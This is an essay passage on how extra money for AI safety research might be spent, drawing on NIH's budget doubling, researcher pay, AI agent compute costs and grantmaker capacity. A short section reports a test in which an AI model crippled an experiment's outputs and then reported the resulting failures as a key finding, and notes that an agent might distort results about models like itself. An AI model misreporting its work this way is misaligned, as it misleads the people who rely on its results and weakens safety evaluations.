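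Suppose a nonprofit employs 20 researchers at $200,000 each and wants to hire ten more from AI companies, who would each accept $350,000. If it pays everyone the higher salary, its payroll rises from $4 million to $10.5 million. Each extra researcher effectively costs $650,000, and $3 million of the increase goes to people it already employed. The elasticity is about 0.7, close to the rough figure for physicists in the 1980s.

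But some of the original 20 might have left for a lab at the old salary. If five would have left, the higher pay gives the group 30 researchers instead of 15, and each of the additional 15 costs $500,000. That is still expensive, but it may be a good price for people who can supervise others.

A recruit's value to the field also depends on where they come from. Goolsbee counted it as a loss when government money made it harder for companies to do research, but a donor who thinks capabilities work is dangerous may be happy to take researchers away from it. Hiring someone from a lab's own safety team is a smaller gain, and could be a loss if that person had more influence inside the company. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at frontier labs could do more good by starting their own projects, and has set up Project Tailwind to find and fund ambitious founders.

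Higher pay may also attract people who care mainly about money. Anthropic has this problem on a larger scale. Fore reports that Anthropic's interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted on an anonymous forum that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy.

A low nonprofit salary screens out some of these people without anyone having to ask such a question, but it also puts off committed people with children or debts. A nonprofit that matched a lab's base salary would keep some of this screening effect, because it has no shares to offer and would usually still pay much less overall.

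The Anthropic listing could eventually make recruitment cheaper. Once employees can sell their shares, some will be rich enough to take a safety job at almost any salary. Until then, many have a strong financial reason to stay.

### Buying research labour as computing

In the 1990s, a funder with plenty of money could do little about a shortage of scientists. Buying more computers and laboratory equipment, an option Romer considered, could not make up for the shortage. Manufacturers can supply equipment quickly, but it made up only 5–7% of research spending at American universities.

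AI safety groups can now spend heavily on computing, both to run experiments and to pay for AI agents that do some of a researcher's work. These groups are much too small to raise the price of computing. Suppose research depends equally on people and computing, so that output is proportional to √(N × C), where N is the number of researchers and C is the amount of computing, and a group spends half its budget on each. If the supply of researchers has an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the budget buys 26% more people and 100% more computing, which together produce 59% more research. If a laboratory spent only 6% of its budget on equipment, and the formula were weighted to match, doubling its budget would produce only about 30% more research.

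OpenAI is the best-documented case of a company buying research labour in this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. The figure was just over $600 in mid-August (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

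At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, well above the highest base salary in Anthropic's range. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to use its own models, but an outside nonprofit might have to pay full price. Giving each of the field's roughly 600 technical researchers the same allowance would cost about $360 million a year, almost a fifth of what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. A surge could therefore pay for a lot of extra research capacity without raising anyone's salary.

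The agents may be good value at that price. Kahn reports that in August OpenAI's agents did 3.1 days of work for each day its human researchers worked. If that ratio also held for the median researcher, a day of agent work cost around $200. A staff engineer at Anthropic costs at least $1,280 a day in base pay alone. This comparison makes the agents look cheaper than they are, because a person still has to assign and check their work.

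### How much work is left for people

Working without help, OpenAI's agents in October completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the complex code that serves models to users.

What a researcher gains also depends on the time spent supervising. Let p be the share of tasks an agent completes, and let c be the time a person spends explaining and checking each one, as a fraction of the time it would take to do the task alone. If the person then has to redo the failures, research output per person is multiplied by

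1 ÷ (c + 1 − p)

| Share of tasks completed | Output if supervision takes 10% of the time | Output if it takes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.18 times | 0.95 times |
| 46% | 1.56 times | 1.19 times |
| 79% | 3.23 times | 1.96 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 3.33 times |

At a 25% success rate, agents that need a lot of supervision make the researcher slightly slower. Even agents that never fail can multiply output by at most 3.33 if checking each task takes 30% as long as doing it. So once agents are good, faster checking matters more than further improvements in their success rate.

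The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, since a failed attempt often contains something useful. But OpenAI's figures may overstate how well agents perform, because its researchers choose which tasks to hand over and, as The Rundown AI notes, the success charts leave out uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but the researchers also had more computing power, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

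Anthropic's estimate is consistent with this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to measure how much AI research is done by AI. By its measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from general instructions while people supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude judge how much of each kind of work was automated. No kind of work was fully autonomous.

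An AI model's rating of its own contribution is not ideal evidence. There is an outside check, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it describes wide uncertainty on both sides about how to interpret the evidence.

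### Whether agents can do safety research

Epoch AI's tests are a better guide to what a safety nonprofit could expect, because Epoch is a small research organisation and the tasks come from its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models in October met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its employees. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. A person would still have had to revise or reject every piece of work.

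In one test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The same mistake could badly mislead someone testing whether a model can help make a weapon, because a dangerous model that had no room to answer would look safe.

Newer models have improved but still have similar problems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives the best model an average score of about 82%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. They relied on their first attempts, were poor at picking out the key findings and rated their own output above better work by people. More computing can allow more attempts, but that helps only if something can reliably choose the best one.

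How far money can replace people in AI safety therefore depends on the kind of research. When agents search for prompts that make a model break its rules, another program can often confirm that a prompt works, so a group could run thousands of attempts and have its staff look only at the successes. But no simple program can confirm that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere. A researcher has to judge whether the experiment was a fair test, and may also have to consider whether the agent that ran it would distort a result about models like itself.

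Academic scientists also still do a good deal of checking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests for help with carrying out research, and did so more often when the work needed more expertise. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, which might be expected to play down the need for checking.

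For most well-funded nonprofits, the main limit will therefore probably shift from the number of researchers to the number who can direct agents and check their work. Computing will still limit some projects, especially those that train large models. But Anthropic says safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model. A nonprofit with a large grant can also rent more computing within days, while finding another good research lead takes longer.

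This brings back Goolsbee's problem in a narrower form, for research leads. Agents make good leads more productive, and therefore more valuable to both labs and nonprofits. The supply of good leads responds slowly to higher pay, so a large share of the money funders add for their salaries may raise their pay rather than fund more research. Routine research work could meanwhile get cheaper as agents do more of it.

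The shortage could ease if agents learned to check research as well as they do the easier parts of it. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Until agents can judge experiments that reliably, a grant for computing is most useful to a group whose senior researchers have time to read the results.

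## Who chooses what gets funded: review panels and a few dozen grantmakers

Good judgement is also scarce when funders choose which proposals to pay for. NIH asks panels of outside scientists to score proposals, while AI safety funders mostly rely on grantmakers, employees who investigate proposals and recommend what to fund. NIH's panels had too many applications for the money available when its budget doubling ended, whereas AI safety's grantmakers say they don't have enough time to give away the money they have.

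### How a study section scores an application

According to *NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012), three members of a study section first read each R01 application and judge whether the problem matters, the methods are sound, the idea is new, and the team and its institution suit the work. NIH asks them to ignore the cost. The full panel then discusses the stronger applications, usually about half, and every member scores them anonymously.

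NIH averages the scores and converts the average into a percentile, so that applications to a harsh panel can compete with those to a generous one. Each part of an institute then funds applications almost strictly in percentile order until its money for new grants runs out. Rejected applicants can revise their applications to answer the reviewers' criticisms and resubmit them.

### More applications for fewer grants

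NIH received more applications after its budget stalled. Freeman and Van Reenen collected the figures below, which cover R01s and similar grants. Experienced applicants are scientists NIH had funded before.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants: applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| First-time applicants: awards | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| First-time applicants: success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
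| Experienced applicants: applications | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Experienced applicants: awards | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Experienced applicants: success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

During the doubling, awards roughly kept pace with applications. Between 2003 and 2006, awards fell by almost a fifth, while applications from first-time applicants rose by 12% and those from experienced applicants rose by 21%. If experienced scientists had applied no more often than in 2003, their success rate would have fallen to 28.6%. Because of the extra applications, it fell to 23.6% instead.

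Freeman and Van Reenen explain the rise with a simple model. A scientist who needs one grant wins with probability p for each proposal, values the grant at V and spends c on writing each proposal. A second proposal helps only if it wins and the first one fails, so it is worth writing when

p(1 − p)V > c

Suppose a grant is worth ten times the effort of applying. If each of a scientist's proposals has a 95% chance of success, a second one adds only 4.75% of the grant's value but takes effort worth 10%, so one is enough. If budget cuts reduce that chance to 80%, the second proposal adds 16% and is worthwhile. Strong scientists therefore write more proposals when money gets tighter. Scientists with less than a 10% chance are better off not applying.

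NIH's counts only partly support this. The number of experienced scientists applying each year rose by 17% between 2003 and 2006, but applications per person rose only from 1.29 to 1.34. Some of the additional applicants were probably reapplying after a rejection the year before, which fits the model. Others had presumably started laboratories during the boom and now needed money to run them.

Winning a grant also took longer. In 1998, 61% of successful first-time applicants won with their original proposal. By 2003 the share had fallen to 49%, and by 2007 to 28%. Amending a proposal could delay a project by perhaps a year. The freeze was not the only cause, since the share had been 86% in 1980 and kept falling while the budget doubled.

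All this made more work for reviewers. NIH received 4.1 applications per award for new projects in 2003 and 6.1 in 2006. Each application had three initial readers, so there were about 12 initial reviews per award in 2003 and 18 in 2006. Many reviewers were also writing more proposals of their own.

### Why tight money may make science cautious

Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that scientists facing such odds may avoid big questions and choose manageable, fashionable topics. Averaging reviewers' scores gives them a reason to do so. Suppose three reviewers give a safe proposal 8, 8 and 8 out of 10, and a bold one 10, 9 and 4. The averages are 8 and 7.7. If the panel can fund everything above 7.5, both proposals get funded. If a budget freeze raises the cutoff to 7.9, only the safe one gets funded, although two of the three reviewers preferred the bold one.

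Panels also like to see preliminary results. According to Azoulay and colleagues, applicants have often finished two of the three parts of their proposed research before they apply. This preference helps laboratories that already have money and makes it harder to propose something nobody has tried.

The best-known example is Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, who asked NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised dropping the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. The grant let him spend most of the money on that project anyway, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the results in 2007. But NIH funded 44% of experienced scientists' applications in 1980, so its panels were cautious long before the freeze. Nobody seems to have measured directly whether NIH science became more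 cautious after 2003.

There is better evidence that how a funder treats failure affects how much risk scientists take. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biology, chooses people instead of projects. It appoints them for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and gives those it drops two more years of money. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, most of whom depended on NIH. It gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group.

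HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than the prize winners, and 96% more papers that ranked among the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had published before their appointment. NIH panels scored their grant applications lower than the prize winners'. Some of the difference in output may come from HHMI's skill at spotting talent, since it did not choose its scientists at random, and some from its generous budgets. The increase in flops is harder to explain that way, and suggests that these scientists took more risks.

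### How well panels pick winners

Danielle Li and Leila Agha did the largest test of NIH's panels in 2015, using about 130,000 grants. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of the evidence, reports their main result that when a grant's score was one standard deviation worse, its research had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents.

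But a later reanalysis found that nearly all of the panels' ability to predict which grants would succeed came from the top 2% of scores. Among grants in the top 20%, the more successful of two grants had the better score only about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even the result for the top 2% may partly reflect fame, since well-known scientists tend to get both good scores and citations.

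The freeze therefore moved NIH's cutoff into the range where scores are least useful. NIH funded 24% of applications for new projects in 2003 and 16% in 2006. Panels can recognise weak applications fairly well, but after 2003 they had to reject many good ones, and their choices among the good ones may have been close to random.

Experiments with reviewers support the same conclusion. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published a study of mock NIH panels in which 43 reviewers judged 25 real applications, and found essentially no agreement between reviewers of the same application. NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the study tested whether reviewers could tell good proposals apart. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding but only 33–35% of the time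 on the top-scoring ones, and more expert reviewers did no better.

Reviewer agreement is also low at other funders. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), nine programmes at the National Science Foundation scored between 0.18 and 0.37, and the Austrian Science Fund between 0.38 and 0.55, according to *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors associated with disagreement had small effects, so there is no obvious way to fix the problem by choosing reviewers differently.

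But changing who reviews can change most of the selections. *Applicants as reviewers* compared a panel with a system in which applicants score one another's proposals. The panel chose 11 proposals and the applicants chose 10, but only three were the same. The panel's reviewers had shortlisted nine of the applicants' 10 choices, so the two groups mostly agreed about which proposals were worth considering but disagreed about which were best.

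AI safety therefore loses less than one might expect by doing without panels. It still needs a way to screen out poor proposals.

### How an AI safety grant gets approved

Most AI safety grants depend on far fewer people. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving who posts as lukeprog, describes three kinds of work there. Grantmakers answer proposals, renew old grants, and look for gaps in the field and then recruit someone to start an organisation that fills them. NIH's panels do nothing like the third, which people in the field call active grantmaking.

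Grantmakers consider both the plan and the people behind it. The guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, says that AI safety grantmakers rarely calculate a grant's cost-effectiveness. They rely instead on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They also talk to people who have worked with the applicant, and sometimes to neutral experts. One grantmaker first looks for reasons to reject a proposal quickly, to leave more time for the strongest ones.

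The grantmaker can then reshape the project by, for example, suggesting a new hire, asking for a bigger budget, or making the second half of the money depend on results. These examples are from *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), which draws on two and a half years at Coefficient Giving. The grantmaker then writes a recommendation for a senior colleague, usually the only other person who has to approve the grant. This process let Coefficient Giving approve $10 million for Tsimerman's institute in twelve days, while an NIH review takes at least three months.

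Speed matters most when the applicant has other options. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a frontier lab and had other job offers. They started a new organisation with Coefficient Giving's money, and Brewer thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them.

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that between 30 and 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, or 70 to 90 counting managers and advisers. Hazell spent 20 minutes on this rough estimate. By summer the main funders together had about 110 AI safety staff, but many of them do other work.

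In late 2025 Coefficient Giving had three grant investigators for technical safety, and the team made more than $140 million of grants that year. NIH's average R01 is $1.7 million, so the same money would pay for about 82 of them. At a 20% success rate, NIH would have to consider about 410 applications and collect more than 1,200 initial reviews. Coefficient Giving's team had grown from one investigator to three in a year, while its grants rose from $40 million to $140 million, and its members thought the average quality of the grants had held up. They were judging their own work, but the result suggests that good opportunities had been going unfunded.

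AI safety funders are more like HHMI than NIH in that they bet on people. But HHMI mostly chooses scientists who have already shown they can run a laboratory, and a panel of outside scientists reviews them before HHMI renews their funding. An AI safety funder may back a first-time founder and then decide by itself whether the grant worked, so HHMI's success is only weak evidence for the way AI safety funders give.

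### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads its decisions more widely. It recruits temporary grantmakers, called recommenders, who know the field and spend a month or two on applications alongside their usual work. Each recommender estimates how useful further money would be to each applicant. A computer program lets the recommenders take turns giving small amounts to whichever applicant they value most at that point. Donors decide how much money each recommender controls.

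This method treats disagreement very differently from an NIH panel. The bold proposal that scored 10, 9 and 4 could get money here because its strongest supporter can fund it without persuading anyone else. The same rule lets one person fund a bad project by mistake, so the method depends on recommenders noticing when a project could do harm.

It is also slower than a single grantmaker. Applicants in 2026 typically waited four or five months between the fund's deadline and its results. Lightcone Commons, which uses the same method, planned to take two months and run four rounds a year.

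### Whether grantmakers are the bottleneck

Muehlhauser argued in May 2026 that the shortage of grantmakers was holding back the whole field. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and hiring one fewer usually meant that money would go unspent for another year. Hazell had made a similar case in March, after regularly seeing plausibly good enough proposals rejected or left waiting too long because nobody had time to evaluate them.

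Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had already said that a lack of grantmakers was limiting its giving. Open Philanthropy warned applicants to one open call that it might have to pause submissions if it lacked the staff to read them. By March 2026 Coefficient Giving had paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for active grantmaking.

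Marcus Abramovitch, replying to Muehlhauser on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew the opposite conclusion from the arithmetic. If about 1,400 people worked in AI safety and 50 were grantmakers, each grantmaker had only 28 people to cover, or fewer than three organisations of ten people. Many of the 1,400 worked for companies or governments and did not need grants. Abramovitch suggested that some grantmakers might do more good by working on projects instead.

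A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was too low, and that the better comparison was with the people who could work in AI safety if funded. This is a reasonable reply for active grantmaking, which brings new people into the field, but it is weaker for renewals. A grantmaker responsible for three established organisations should be able to read their plans every year and have plenty of time left.

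The blogger Scott Alexander raised a more practical objection, asking why obvious grantees were still short of money if millions of dollars were unspent. He named five groups, including Apollo, METR and MATS, that could each make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary recommenders, who have sometimes included Alexander, manage to fund such groups after a month or two of work. In his view, either this work is easy enough for Coefficient Giving to do too, or it is so hard that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop doing it.

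Muehlhauser would not discuss the five groups individually but gave several reasons why a good group might still need money. It might want funders other than Coefficient Giving, or its next project might be less valuable than its existing work. Its needs might have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving could not check again every few months. Or it might be waiting in the queue. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all five, most of them within the past year.

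Muehlhauser also said that most of the new hires' time would go into strategy and active grantmaking, which take far longer than answering applications, so the two sides were partly arguing about different jobs. Alexander's objection shows that more money could go to established groups without many new staff, but not that the field has enough people to find founders for organisations that don't exist yet.

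Whether that slower work deserves so many people depends on how often it succeeds. Aaron Scher, another commenter, doubted that it justified hiring without better evidence. If there is plenty of money but few strong applicants, some grantmakers might be more useful as founders. Favaloro's experience gives this some support. When Open Philanthropy looked for excellent technical projects it had missed, it found surprisingly few that were ready for funding. Muehlhauser and Hazell both say that active grantmaking has gone well, but Hazell adds that many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish.

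The hiring round left open whether the shortage was real. Coefficient Giving extended the deadline because it had too few applications, then told rejected candidates that it had received more than 1,500. Some readers took this as proof that there was no shortage. But most applicants may have known little about the field, and Muehlhauser said that new graduates could do the job only if experienced managers had time to supervise them. The same shortage of senior people limits research groups.

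Coefficient Giving sped up its process in the spring, then committed slightly more in August than in all of 2025, which suggests that slow procedures were a large part of the problem. Its staff cannot have grown twelvefold, so bigger grants and shorter investigations must explain most of the increase. August may have been unusual, especially since a single grant can be worth $160 million. Coefficient Giving still says that staff time is its main limit, which is plausible if most of the remaining work is slow.

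### When quick decisions are better

If grantmakers' time is scarcer than money, they may do better by checking each proposal less carefully. Suppose half of all proposals are good. A careful grantmaker investigates 40 a year and judges 80% of them correctly, while a quick one investigates 80 and judges 70% correctly.

| | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals investigated | 40 | 80 |
| Good projects funded | 16 | 28 |
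| Bad projects funded | 4 | 12 |

If money is plentiful and bad projects only waste it, the quick grantmaker does much more good than the careful one. The careful one does better only if a bad project does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a good project does good.

AI safety grants can do harm. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash, or poor research that discredited a promising approach. One critic of Muehlhauser's post brought up Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which looks much worse now that OpenAI is racing to build powerful AI. Most grants for research or training probably carry less risk than these. That suggests deciding quickly on ordinary renewals and taking more care with political campaigns and anything that could speed up AI development.

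Funders seem to be moving in this direction. Hazell said in June that AI safety grantmakers had become less demanding about the depth of investigations over the past year.

### A few people's views

NIH's panels may push science towards whatever most reviewers find acceptable. In AI safety, the direction of research depends more on what a few grantmakers know and have time to think about. Hazell recalls that even a week spent on an area nobody at Coefficient Giving had properly examined could turn up exciting projects. That is encouraging for new grantmakers, but it also means that other good areas may be getting no money because the right person hasn't had time to look at them.

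Active grantmaking increases this influence because the funder chooses the topic, whereas a scientist who applies to NIH normally chooses their own. Muehlhauser's list of projects that should exist includes a credible scorecard for AI companies and ways to verify agreements about AI. These may well be good ideas, but if the funder is wrong about what the field needs, someone it recruited to start a project is less likely to say so than a scientist with a rival idea.

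Donors also limit what grantmakers can support. 80,000 Hours warns that donors may overrule their staff, as happened when Good Ventures stopped funding whole categories of work. As a private foundation, Good Ventures also cannot pay for election campaigns and faces tight legal limits on funding lobbying. Longview Philanthropy, which advises other donors, runs a fund that looks for projects whose value a wide range of donors can easily understand. Each restriction is sensible for the organisation that follows it, but together they make it easier to fund a respectable research group than a controversial campaign, even if the campaign would do more good.

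Personal ties matter more when grantmakers have little time, because a recommendation from someone they trust is quick to check. People outside the field's usual circles find it hard to get one. *Grantmaking*, a page about FAR.AI's $12 million grant programme, says only researchers nominated by established experts can apply, because FAR.AI has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. Muehlhauser says much of Coefficient Giving's success in starting organisations has come from people outside its immediate networks, so a bias toward insiders is not inevitable.

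Grantmakers' power also makes it harder for them to learn when they are wrong. Applicants flatter them and may treat a passing remark as a condition of funding. NIH reviewers have less of this problem because no single reviewer can award a grant.

### What rejected applicants cannot find out

An unsuccessful NIH applicant at least knows that three scientists read the proposal and that it was rejected for its low scores. An unsuccessful AI safety applicant may not know whether anyone thought the idea was bad or had no time to consider it, because funders ration their attention as well as their money.

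Even applicants who get a full investigation may learn little from it. In its email rejecting the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas but expressed doubts about its political skills and lobbying record. It gave no scores and did not explain what a successful group would have done differently. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a small funder that often supports individuals, one manager scores each application from −5 to +5, others may add their own scores, and the fund approves applications with a high enough average. But each score is still a single overall impression, and the fund sent the Center for AI Policy only a standard rejection.

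Other funders also lose useful information. A grantmaker who finds an unfunded project has to work out whether somebody else rejected it for a good reason. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which applicants it admires but has no time to investigate, and which it has doubts about. This would take little effort and could prevent both missed opportunities and repeated mistakes. Funders would have to handle private complaints about people carefully, which is one reason they can't publish everything.

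A new platform working with Manifund announced a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and promised to make all applications, reviews and decisions public. This openness is easier with small grants, because a mistake wastes less money and grantmakers have fewer secrets to protect.

Li and Agha could study NIH's review panels because NIH had kept the panels' scores for decades. Without such records, nobody can do a similar study of AI safety grantmaking. If AI safety grantmakers wrote down a score and a prediction before each decision, they could learn within a few years whose judgement was most reliable and whether long investigations improved it.

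### Whether outside review could help

AI safety does have peer review, but mostly for finished papers. Researchers submit many of them to large machine-learning conferences, where several anonymous reviewers judge each one. These reviewers often disagree too. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

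A journal devoted to alignment could find reviewers who knew the subject better, but they would still review the work only after someone had funded it. Published reviews would be most useful at renewal, when a funder wants to know what a research group has achieved. They would be much less useful for judging a new organisation, and almost useless for judging a fellowship or a lobbying group, which may never publish a paper.

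Funders could instead ask outsiders to review proposals, but doing this for every application would take a lot of scarce time. 80,000 Hours says that a single call can attract 500 proposals. If three people each spent half a day on every proposal, the reviews would take 750 working days, or about three years of full-time work for one person. The evidence from NIH suggests that the reviews would do little beyond screening out weak proposals, which one grantmaker can probably do in less time.

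Outside review makes more sense for the largest grants. Three experts could each spend a week on a proposal like the one for Resolution. At $2,000 a day each, this would cost $30,000, about 0.02% of the $160 million grant, and delay it by perhaps two weeks. Independent reviewers would be hard to find, since most people who know the subject well work for a frontier lab, depend on the same funder or hope to apply to it. Mathematicians and computer scientists from outside the field could judge some of the technical plans, and the funder could collect their scores before sharing its own opinion.

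## Whether the added projects are weaker

Even a funder with perfect judgement might get less for its money during a surge, because it has already funded the best proposals. People tend to confuse three separate worries about the extra money. It may go to lower-ranked projects, it may give established groups more than they can use well, and it may lead researchers to relabel existing work, so that the field appears to grow faster than it does. Avoiding one problem can make another worse. For example, a funder that stops giving more to its best groups has to go further down its list of new ones.

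### Projects just below the funding line

NIH used some of its 2009 stimulus money to fund applications that had scored well but narrowly missed the cutoff in 2008 or 2009. Nearly all the applicants had applied before they knew about the stimulus, so it could not have influenced what they proposed. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compares 2,790 of these projects with 9,866 that answered the same calls for proposals but were funded from NIH's regular budget.

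| Measure | Stimulus projects compared with regular ones |
|---|---|
| Citations of the project's most-cited paper | 9.9% fewer |
| The same, per dollar | 13.8% fewer |
| Chance of a paper in the top 5% by citations | 2.2 percentage points lower |
| Chance of publishing nothing | No difference |

The added projects were slightly weaker. If citations measured value and every project cost the same, funding 28% more projects would have raised the total value by about 25% and lowered the average by 2%. The stimulus projects tended to start later, so they had less time to produce results. Their later start does not explain the gap, which was at least as large among projects that started in the same five months.

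This fits the earlier evidence that NIH's panels can barely rank good applications against each other. Funding slightly further down such a list therefore does little to lower the quality of the projects.

Lower-ranked projects can also matter in ways that citations miss. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a study of the grants that NIH would not have made between 1980 and 2007 if its budget had been that much smaller. More than half of the new drugs approved this century have patents that cite at least one paper from those grants, and the study found no sign that the linked work was of lower quality. But a citation does not prove that a drug needed the research, and only 14 drugs had patents that directly acknowledged support from one of the grants.

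The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren estimated how much a grant adds to its winner's output by comparing scientists who scored just above NIH's funding line with those just below it. The two groups should have been almost equally good. Winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of about 7%.

Many of the unsuccessful applicants probably found money elsewhere, so this result probably makes the grants look like worse value than they were. If a typical unsuccessful applicant raised $1 million from other sources, the comparison would show what the remaining $700,000 bought, not the full $1.7 million. It also can't show whether projects near the funding line were weaker than those at the top, because it covers only scientists near the line.

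### More money for the same people

The evidence for falling returns is more consistent when one scientist receives several grants. NIH staff analysed the support and output of over 71,000 scientists and found that output rose more slowly than funding. Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, estimates that an extra dollar adds the most when a scientist receives about $400,000 a year, roughly one average R01 grant. Above that level, each extra dollar adds less, although total output can keep rising.

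NIH has twice tried to act on these findings. In 2017 it proposed limiting each scientist to the equivalent of three R01s, but dropped the plan within about a month, after famous researchers and universities objected. NIH's *Proposal to Cap the Number of Simultaneous Research Project Grants* (2026) suggests a limit of two, three or four grants. A limit of two would free $3.5 billion, enough for about 5,230 more grants. NIH also suggests that scientists who run very large laboratories may be unable to supervise them properly.

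Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* objects that the studies show only correlation, and that papers and citations are poor measures of discovery. For instance, scientists with many grants may do more expensive kinds of work. It suggests that NIH run an experiment, favouring scientists with few or no grants in one randomly chosen group of applications but not in another.

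Even if returns fall as a laboratory's budget grows, a funder may do better to expand that laboratory than to fund a newcomer, who may be less able. Suppose a laboratory's output is proportional to its budget raised to the power b, where b is less than 1. Doubling the budget then adds 2^b − 1 times its original output. Giving the same money to a new laboratory is better only if the newcomer would produce more than that. The threshold is 62% of the established laboratory's original output if b is 0.7, and 87% if b is 0.9.

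### What the doubling produced

None of these comparisons shows what the doubling achieved as a whole. The most obvious way to measure that is to count papers, but people who did so reached opposite conclusions. In *Is the NIH budget saturated?*, Sachs compared biology papers from American laboratories with those from other countries and found no jump during the doubling. The number of American papers on neurons grew by 2.9% a year from 1996 to 1999 and by 3.6% a year from 1999 to 2005. That increase in the growth rate meant only about 4% more papers in 2005 than if the earlier rate had continued.

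McNally (2012), in *Advocacy*, concluded from yearly counts of papers on cancer and heart disease that doubling the budget had effectively doubled scientific output. This evidence is much less convincing, because the figures are raw counts of search results in a database that includes papers from all over the world. China's output was growing very quickly, so the counts would have risen even if American science had stood still.

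Sachs's comparison has problems too. The largest budget increase came in 2003, and a four-year grant awarded that year would still have been producing papers after his counts ended. American laboratories had other sources of money, and the number of journals in the database was growing. His counts also give a paper that changes a field the same weight as one that reports a minor result.

A more careful study, *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller 2018), found that the boom made first grants less productive. It used data on 14,547 scientists to compare first-time R01 winners with similar researchers who had not yet won one, both before the doubling and towards its end. The increase in available money was associated with 14% fewer papers from the winners over five years, 16% fewer citations and 9% less novelty. The fall was largest among the most capable scientists, who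 seemed to have moved to safer projects. The study found no sign that NIH was choosing worse proposals.

If this is right, the main harm of the surge was that good scientists became less ambitious. But the result has other possible explanations. Scientists without an R01 might have found other money more easily during the boom, which would shrink the winners' lead even if the winners did just as well as before. The later winners also spent most of their five years in the freeze, when many had to put more time into writing proposals.

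Measuring the effect of the whole surge would require comparing the NIH with a second NIH that had kept growing at its old rate. Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants is not a substitute, because the doubling affected both groups by changing pay, competition and who decided to become a scientist. Some of its results may also take decades to appear, since today's drugs often rely on very old research.

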